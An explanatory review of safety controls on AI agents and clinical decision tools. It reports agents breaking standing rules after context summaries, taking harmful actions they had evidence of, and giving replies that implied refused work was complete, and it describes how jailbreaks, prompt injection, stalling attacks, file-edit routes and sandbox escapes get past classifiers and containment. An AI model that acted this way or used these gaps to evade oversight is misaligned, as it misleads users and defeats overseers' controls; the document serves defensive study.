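In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied clinicians in Nairobi, who have more at stake than paid testers, during real work. They evaluated AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that they must acknowledge, but they can then continue without changing anything.

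Penda Health, which runs the clinics, gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 sites from January to April 2025. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

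The tool had much less effect in its first month, when clinicians had training but little further encouragement. Clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, but neither difference was statistically significant. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red signal unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the signals. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red signal fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

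Coaching alone can't explain the improvement, because Penda was also fixing delays that made warnings arrive too late. An early design checked the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Later, slow software delayed the responses, and some clinicians didn't write their notes until the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda also had to adjust the alert thresholds, because in testing clinicians could start ignoring alerts when the tool raised too many.

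OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, paid for the study and helped analyse it, and several authors work for Penda. The doctors rated written records, and two doctors often disagreed about whether the same visit contained an error. The doctors found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended on green for treatment, so the absence of a warning was weak evidence that the treatment was right. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

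A randomised trial of the same tool began four days after that study ended, and its main measure was patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was still not significant. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers found that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

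For the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice wholly or mostly appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. The trial used no incentives to encourage uptake, so it may have been closer to the first month of the earlier study than to the months with coaching. Even if clinicians had always followed the advice, the trial might not have produced a clear result, because few patients in either group did badly. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths.

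### Turning advice into a block

If clinicians disregard good advice, one remedy is to stop them from going ahead. Hospitals faced this problem with electronic drug warnings long before language models. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) attribute the modest results of earlier warnings to doctors' low response to them. In a separate trial published the same year, Strom's team tested something close to a hard stop involving warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause dangerous bleeding.

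The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the block or to standard practice. According to Penn Medicine, about 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs produced 342 alerts. Clinicians who met the block dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the hospital's review board ended the trial after six months because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

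At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders that met the block. They gave up 111, so the block prevented about 85 risky orders, but it also delayed treatment for four patients. These counts are not directly comparable, because most of the 85 patients might never have bled, whereas all four patients whose treatment was delayed went without a drug they needed. The trial measured whether clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes, not whether patients were harmed.

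A warning lets the doctor act on knowledge the software lacks, such as that the patient has no good alternative. A block prevents justified overrides as well as careless ones. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously". Strom's example of a justified one was for a prescription of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. A similar case for the refund agent is a refund larger than the customer's payment, which the shop has no reason to allow. A claim that looks odd but may be honest is closer to the warfarin case.

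None of these experiments shows how people respond to the same warnings after a year or more. The hard-stop trial lasted six months, each Kenyan study about twelve weeks, and the approval experiments a single session. Over a longer period, the effect could weaken as people learn to dismiss the messages, or strengthen, as it did at Penda. There, the share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, apparently because they had learned to avoid common mistakes. People might also check their own work less once they expect a tool to do it. These trials are also too small to measure protection against rare disasters. Experimenters can get around this by planting requests that look dangerous, but these are usually harmless, and people may treat them that way.

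### Rules in a model's prompt

Refusing an agent's request stops that one action but is only advisory for what the agent does next. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Written rules are also only advisory. Models don't become habituated to them, but a rule may no longer be in the model's context when it acts.

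AI agents can break standing rules after software condenses a long conversation into a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this effect on seven models. In one scenario, a rule forbids email to anyone outside the company, and after a long stretch of ordinary work the agent is asked to email an outside lawyer. No model broke a rule with the full conversation in view. After a single summary, the models broke rules in 30% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 59%.

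The summaries caused the failures, since models broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary dropped it and never when the summary kept it. A model that had kept every rule under its own summaries broke rules in 53% of runs when it worked from another model's summary. Models broke company-specific rules far more often than norms such as not destroying a production database, which they tend to follow without a reminder. Chen forced the summaries to be short, so the problem may be milder in products that keep more text. Reinserting the rule after each summary brought violations back to zero and took only about 47 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

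Models can also stop following a rule that is still in their context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules during a simulated debugging session and filled the context with descriptions of extra tools. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it included a required incident number every time. An operator who checked only for the number would have thought the model was following its instructions. Two of the other three models with detailed results showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed almost perfectly throughout. Nobody knows whether compliance declines at the same rate for prohibitions with real consequences. Models often use bullet points by default, whereas Chen's tests gave the model one clear occasion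 to break a rule.

Precise wording also matters. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a chatbot that guided people through reflection exercises, found that the chatbot averaged 3.8 sentences per turn when told to "avoid long responses" and 2.3 when limited to two sentences. The chatbot was also told to ask gently challenging questions, but more than half of the participants finished all four exercises without being challenged. This complicates the idea of using code for countable rules and prompts for matters of judgement, because models may be least likely to follow the rules that code can't check.

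Models can also receive information showing that an action is harmful and still take that action. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the agent had to go through the page that revealed the harm, DeepSeek models received that page before deciding in every run, but 39% to 87% of runs still ended in the harmful action. The agents refused the same harm when someone stated it outright.

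### The same rules enforced in code

A check outside the conversation avoids some of these problems. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm whose software stores an obstacle's position separately and verifies each route before the arm moves. Summarizing the conversation can't remove the rule, and the model doesn't have to pick it out from tens of thousands of tokens of other text.

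Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much enforcement improves an agent's performance. Each agent worked through a procurement project in which the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and sometimes mentioned finished work again. It had to perform every permitted step once and refuse the rest. The table shows the share of ten-step projects that two models completed without a mistake.

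| How the rules reached the agent | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions and conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist at every turn | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An explicit instruction, such as "already done" | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus code that refuses forbidden steps | 98% | 98% | 95% |

An accurate checklist helped little, as the agents often repeated steps that it marked as done. Enforcement made the weaker model as reliable as the stronger one, because success no longer depended on the model following instructions. With reasoning switched on, the differences between neighbouring rows were too small to distinguish from chance. A still stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, completed all 32 of its projects from the conversation alone after the instructions said that each step happens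 only once, though 32 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 9%.

Code enforces its version of a rule even when that version is wrong. In this experiment, a model had to identify which step each request referred to before the code could act. When the researchers had the requests reworded, the model misread about 2% of them, or roughly one per 44-turn project. Success fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with explicit instructions. Agents that had only the conversation or the checklist did about as well as before.

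In another test, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when a planned action was due. The smaller model succeeded 63% of the time when it relied on the conversation alone, and 55% when code blocked actions judged not yet due. The code refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were in fact due. As with the warfarin block, most of the damage came from stopping actions that should have gone ahead.

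The model's reply after a refusal can also mislead the user. In 70 of 86 cases where the code refused a step, the smaller model's reply implied that the work was complete. After Zhang and colleagues added a notice of the refusal in the same turn, no reply misled the user in this way across 89 refusals.

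## Laboratory tests of controls that block

A control that blocks actions works whether or not anyone heeds it, but it can still miss harmful actions and stop harmless ones. These error rates differ greatly between classifiers that screen conversations, classifiers that screen an agent's actions, and rules written in code.

### Classifiers on questions and answers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of rules written in ordinary language. For example, Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic generated synthetic training data from these rules and trained the classifiers on it.

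The first generation used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in tests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. An earlier prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing but, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

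*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built the successor. Anthropic first replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the question while the model is still writing, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be plainly harmful given the question. This made the safeguards use 50% more computing power, so Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of a newer version of the exchange classifier. The small classifier reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, about 10% of traffic. It never refuses anything itself, so its false alarms use some computing power but don't bother users.

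They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, and it averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't stop an answer. In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block.

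To compare the versions, testers tried to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
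| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly costs less to run, and Anthropic estimates that it adds only about 1% to the cost of running a large model. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 queries on average, and they would have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the testers' bounties as testing went on.

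Testers in the bounty programme spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on all eight questions. Nobody in the programme found one against the version with the small classifier either, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Vulnerabilities per query measure how hard a system is to defeat, not its miss rate. The closest estimate of a miss rate comes from replaying about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. These attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the probe alone, and less often against the probe combined with a larger classifier. Pairing two ordinary classifiers helped less, because their scores were more closely correlated with each other than with the probe's. The nuclear industry's guide describes the same benefit from diversity. However, attackers who adapt to the filter they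 face have defeated many published filters, so replaying old attacks probably underestimates a new system's miss rate.

Anthropic ran the final version in the background on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags must have been correct, so the false alarm rate was at most about one in 2,000. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original refusal rate of 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, which suggests that the new techniques reduced the rate by about a third.

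### A classifier on an agent's actions

An agent's action can be harder to judge than an answer about weapons, because the same action may be what one user wanted and disastrous for another. Auto mode, the approval classifier in Claude Code, therefore has to determine what the user has authorised.

Many actions never reach the classifier. As Anthropic explains, auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

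- **Tier 1:** Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run without a check. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, although auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
- **Tier 2:** Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because users can review them later through version control.
- **Tier 3:** Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

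The classifier works in two stages. A fast check outputs yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, a slower check reasons about the same material before deciding. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach.

Both checks read the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and malicious text in a file from reaching the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't tell where the agent got a name or a file path. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it therefore blocks some bulk deletions whose target appeared only in earlier output, until the user names the target or the agent writes out the full path.

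Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different inputs. Adding the explanations and outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest overeager ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic tested the two stages on real and artificial actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
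| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no dangerous actions that everyone overlooked.

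In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

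Later changes to the classifier seem to have helped it catch deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and that the improvement held on attacks Apollo had withheld. This test differs from the one with 52 cases, so the 7% does not replace the 17%.

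Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections against Claude models running auto mode, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. This result provides little evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with permission checks switched off.

### The stress test of auto mode

Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that were harder to interpret. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on software infrastructure. Each had a clear purpose but left some details unspecified, such as which resources the agent could touch or how far the effects could reach. They compared each of the 253 actions that changed something with a record of what the user had authorised.

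| | Anthropic's test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | Real actions that someone had noticed | Actions on deliberately ambiguous requests |
| Actions that skipped the classifier | Not reported | 36.8% |
| Dangerous actions missed overall | 17% | 81.0% |
| Dangerous actions missed by the classifier itself | Not reported separately | 70.3% |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | 31.9% of those the classifier judged |

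The two miss rates come from very different cases. Anthropic's analysis had found that the classifier's main weakness was judging consent, and the stress test consists of requests where consent is unclear. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had also warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the difference to the workload and do not regard the results as contradictory.

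Part of the 81% comes from edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. The design relies on dangerous actions going through commands, but an agent can often get the same result by editing a file that records the state of a system. Agents did this most when the usual command was unavailable. On cleanup tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions.

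Errors of judgement mattered more, however, because the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did judge. If it had also checked the file edits with the same accuracy, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81% to about 70%. Blocking more actions would not have been a simple fix, because the classifier was already stopping nearly a third of the harmless actions that reached it.

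The miss rate that a typical user should expect depends on how often people give vague instructions, so it is neither 17% nor 81%. If a fifth of dangerous actions came from requests like those in the stress test, and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52 cases, auto mode would miss about 30% of them. The stress test also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context.

### Judging effects instead of commands

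A classifier that reads only the conversation and the command can miss harm in the code that the command runs, as can a person asked to approve a setup script. For example, the same rebuild command may delete only temporary files in one project but delete the source code in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks for *Shall We Approve?* in which an ordinary request runs a tool that also destroys a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. The agent and the classifier ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so this tested auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models.

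The researchers' own stricter approver, which used the full conversation, cut harm to 17.6% of dangerous tasks but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. They then gave it information about what each command did. Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and gives the approver a short report of the effects. If the approver rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. This reduced harm to 7.8% of dangerous tasks and false blocks to 1.0% of safe twins.

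When a model predicted the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins because the effects remained uncertain. With observation, a typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the snapshot added half a second for each command that went ahead. Observation raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019.

Caper only works for effects that it can contain and reverse. For example, a coding agent can try out a deletion in a workspace, but a refund agent can't send money to a customer's card to see what happens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the tests included no attacker who had adapted to Caper.

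### Rules enforced in code

A symbolic guardrail is a rule that ordinary program code enforces without using a model. A correct rule makes a forbidden action impossible through any route it covers, rather than only less likely, as a classifier does.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, describe six types of rule, using an airline's booking agent as their example:

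| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Validation of a tool call | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the customer |
| Constraint on form | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
| Order of events | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Flow of information | Keep other passengers' details away from the agent |
| Forced confirmation | Require the customer's confirmation through code before a cancellation |
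| Fixed response | Show a standard summary after a cancellation, in place of the model's own words |

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the information the code checks. In the test of ticket ownership, the agent supplied both the customer's identity and the ticket number. If the agent supplies the wrong identity, the code may compare two records that match but are irrelevant. A login rule that sets the identity beforehand would prevent this.

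A rule also has to be precise enough to write down. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% gave the agent no explicit requirements. Another 24% set only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. They then examined requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. After they excluded statements that no control on the agent could enforce, 126 requirements remained. Code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks.

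Code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements in the airline policy and 17 of 18 in the car policy, or 86% combined, but only 34 of 57 in the medical records policy. Unlike the other two, the medical benchmark came without a safety policy, so the researchers had AI models write one.

The remaining requirements were of four kinds. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral with patients. Others told the agent not to make up information, and others set the order of the conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the travel plans. The rest required common sense. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program cannot easily decide what counts as asking.

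Designers can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this without missing a violation, but the rule would wrongly block many customers who meet the original requirement, such as one who wrote "I want my money back".

The researchers then ran agents with the rules in the prompt alone, and again with code enforcing them as well.

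| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Violations fell to zero in every row once the code was in place. This result was guaranteed, because the same code detects and blocks violations, and it excludes every requirement that code cannot express. For medical records, the researchers enforced only 23 of the 34 suitable rules, partly because they lacked the expertise to write the others, such as a rule specifying the correct dosage units for each drug. Most of the effort in symbolic guardrails goes into writing them, since the checks take little compute to run.

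The agents also completed at least as many tasks with the controls as without them, which is the more informative result. The improvement was too large to attribute to chance in the car and medical tests, but not in the airline tests, which had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, because an agent that receives a clear reason for a refusal can correct its mistake instead of finishing the task wrongly. They did not measure a false alarm rate directly, but frequent mistaken blocks would probably have reduced the number of completed tasks.

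Rules can still raise false alarms when a user gives permission in a form that the code does not read. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines 22 test runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in free text, but the system did not use free text to build its list of allowed recipients. In another, a user named a file and asked the agent to share it with a colleague outside the company. The agent shared the file without opening it, which broke a rule requiring it to read documents before sharing them externally, even though the user had already chosen the file.

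### What mistaken blocks cost

When a constitutional classifier wrongly refuses a student's chemistry question, the student gets no answer. At one refusal per 2,000 queries, few users will notice, but a service handling a million queries a day could refuse up to 500 legitimate ones. An agent can usually find another way to proceed when auto mode wrongly blocks an action, so the user loses a little time.

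Agents take many actions per session, however, so even a low false alarm rate can affect many sessions. At a rate of 0.4% per action, about one in ten sessions of 26 actions will include a mistaken block. False alarms alone could therefore produce a figure that Anthropic cites from Gusto, a payroll company, where about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic treats the figure as evidence that auto mode was useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but only a review of the blocked actions would show how many were dangerous.

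Some detectors raise too many false alarms to be used for blocking. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners for malicious "skill" files, which give coding agents extra instructions. On 1,500 harmless files, one scanner that relied on fixed patterns flagged 50.4% and another flagged 17.4%. SkillGate's own detector flagged 1.13%.

A detector can achieve a low false alarm rate by rarely flagging anything, so a low rate isn't enough by itself. Adding a language model to one of the scanners cut its false alarm rate to 0.73%, but mainly because it then flagged few files, even malicious ones. Wu and colleagues tested a safety model that blocked none of the safe twins, but it blocked none of the dangerous commands either. If a developer publishes only a false alarm rate, it can show that a blocker is tolerable to use but not that it protects anyone.

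### When a blocker gives no answer

Every action has to wait for a preventive control, so a slow control can stop an agent just as a refusal can. Guardrails that reason at length before giving a verdict are especially vulnerable to delays. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile text in material an agent reads can stall such a guardrail. In four agent systems, the longest delays were between 18 and 148 times the normal time. Where several agents shared one guardrail, a single stalled check also delayed the others.

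A time limit does not solve the problem. An attacker who stalls the guardrail until time runs out can bypass it if it fails open, or deny service to legitimate users if it fails closed. Using a more capable model did not reliably help, since some of them reasoned for even longer.

This weakens Cisco's argument for failing open, which is that a brief gap in inspection does less harm than disabling a developer's tools. The argument is reasonable if failures are accidental, because accidents will rarely coincide with a dangerous action. But an attacker who can cause a failure can also choose its timing, so even a gap of a few seconds is long enough for a dangerous action to go uninspected.

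According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode fails closed, meaning that it denies an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict. In some of these cases it doesn't notify the user, who may notice only that the agent is making no progress.

The refund shop could fail closed without stopping every refund. It could hold only the refund whose check has stalled and send it to a member of staff. It could also use a simple rule for small cases, such as paying any refund under $20 that matches an order and falls within a daily limit. Comparing a few numbers takes the same time whatever the customer has written, so nobody could stall that rule through the wording of a message.

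## Measurements of what limits the damage

Containment controls limit what an action can affect whether or not anything recognises it as harmful, while a blocker has to recognise a harmful action to stop it. Each containment control limits only one quantity, such as the number of systems an agent can reach or the money it can spend in an hour.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher at the company tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid an instruction to send out login credentials among routine steps. Claude sent them out in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and network connections would have stopped the attack.

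| Control | What it limits | What it does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files and systems the agent can reach | Damage inside the boundary |
| Network limit | Addresses the agent can contact | Misuse of a permitted address |
| Least privilege | Kinds of action open to the agent | Misuse of access that the task requires |
| Short-lived credential | Time for which access lasts | Harm done before it expires |
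| Spending or rate cap | Money or actions per period | Cheap but serious harm, and losses below the cap |
| Staged release | People exposed to an undiscovered fault | Severity for the first users, and faults too rare to show up early |
| Automatic shutdown | Time the agent runs after a stop order | Harm before the order, and actions already sent |

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. Anthropic uses three designs. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Code's sandbox runs on the user's computer, lets commands write only inside the project folder, and denies network access by default. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that can access little of the computer beyond the folder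 the user selects. Anthropic chose the stricter boundary for Cowork because office workers are less likely than programmers to be able to judge a command they are asked to approve.

File and network limits depend on each other. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and an agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

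Anthropic warns in its documentation that, even with both limits, data the agent can read may leak through any connection it is allowed to make, and the agent can still alter any project files it can write to. Allowing the agent to contact an address can also permit more than was intended. Anthropic learned from an outside report that data could leave Cowork through a service Cowork needed to run. It now thinks of a list of allowed addresses as a grant of capabilities, because the agent can use every function available at each address. For example, if the refund shop lets its agent contact the payment provider, it may also be allowing payments to new accounts.

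Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how much a sandbox adds to a rule-based gate that approves or refuses each action. Of 117 dangerous commands written to evade the gate, 30.8% got through with the gate alone and 7.7% with the gate and a sandbox. Those figures rely on a model of how the sandbox behaves, so Jing also ran commands with the real sandbox switched on and then off. In 88 valid pairs of runs, the sandbox stopped 45 commands that ran without it. Of 66 commands that fairly tested the real sandbox, 5 had some effect. Three of these deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox lets the agent work, but one escaped the sandbox.

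A sandbox can also fail open without anyone noticing. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that a sandbox may "fall back silently" when the agent runs in a container that lacks the features the sandbox needs. Even a working sandbox can make detection harder. Companies evaluating Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Stronger isolation may therefore slow the response to harm inside the sandbox.

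### Where a control sits and what it can check

A control's coverage depends on where it sits. Claude Code's sandbox, for instance, restricts shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools, which run outside it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) measures such gaps. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them each of eight control designs would check. One design has no control, and another places the control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to use files and networks.

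| Position of the control | Paths checked, in theory | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its remote tools | 1 of 15 | Full contents of the requests it receives |
| The same gateway, with local tools routed through it and direct network connections blocked | 3 of 15, with 1 more prevented | Full contents of the requests it receives |
| Inside the agent software | 5 of 15 | Values passed to a tool and, in some designs, the tool's name and the session |
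| Kernel | 13 of 15 | Files and addresses used, but not the request behind them |

Five of the 15 paths escape every design below the kernel. Combining a gateway with controls inside the agent software therefore adds detail about actions that one of them already checks, but leaves those five paths uncontrolled. Using different vendors and models for the two controls wouldn't close the gap, because neither can check an action it never receives. A network block can prevent one of the other paths that the in-agent controls miss, and coverage of the rest depends on how the operator connects the parts.

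Controls in the kernel have the widest coverage but the least information about what an agent's actions mean. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), they cannot distinguish a file written for a legitimate reason from one written because someone planted false information in the agent's memory. A control that inspects the agent's intent might distinguish them, but a tool that passes the inspection can still do something else once it runs. *AgentKernel* proposes checking the intent and then having the kernel restrict the tool to the operations that the intent requires.

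To test a control, guardscope runs a fixed set of actions and compares the control's log with the operating system's record. It classifies an action as "checked" if the control made a decision about it, "bypassed" if it took effect without a decision, and "prevented" if something outside the control's rules, such as a network block, stopped it. The comparison is necessary because a control logs only the actions that reach it, so its log can't reveal a bypass.

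The test used 15 actions, but they covered only 4 of the 15 paths. A gateway and in-agent controls together checked 7 actions, and the other 8 bypassed them. ActPlane, the kernel-level product tested, also checked 7, far fewer than its position allows in theory, because it monitors only some of the operations that pass through the kernel. Its 8 misses included all 7 actions that the gateway and in-agent controls checked, so all three controls together should have checked 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers in this way but did not test that combination.

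The results for the other 11 paths come from analysis of the designs. The actions were scripted, so the test did not include an agent trying to get around the controls. "Checked" means only that a control had the chance to decide. Auto mode, for example, checked many of the dangerous actions in its stress test but allowed most of them. Coverage limits what a control can catch, and the miss rate determines how much of that it catches.

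Gateways were the largest group among the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified, and most products were in positions with narrow coverage. A shop that buys a gateway for its refund agent would need to find out which of the agent's actions go through it.

A control's position also determines whether it still works after an agent takes over its own machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) puts the enforcement point in a second virtual machine, which the hardware isolates from the agent's, and routes all the agent's file and network requests through it. On a development board, this raised average task time by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Local computing time rose by 33%, but the agent spent most of each task waiting for its model. Airlock does not protect against misuse of services that the agent has permission to use.

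### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. It limits the kinds of harm the agent can do, whereas a sandbox limits where harm can occur. For example, Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent that can only read a database much more widely than one that can write to live systems. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs an agent-security company, suggests that an agent that reconciles invoices should be able to read records and propose corrections, but should need separate authorisation to make a payment or change a supplier's bank details.

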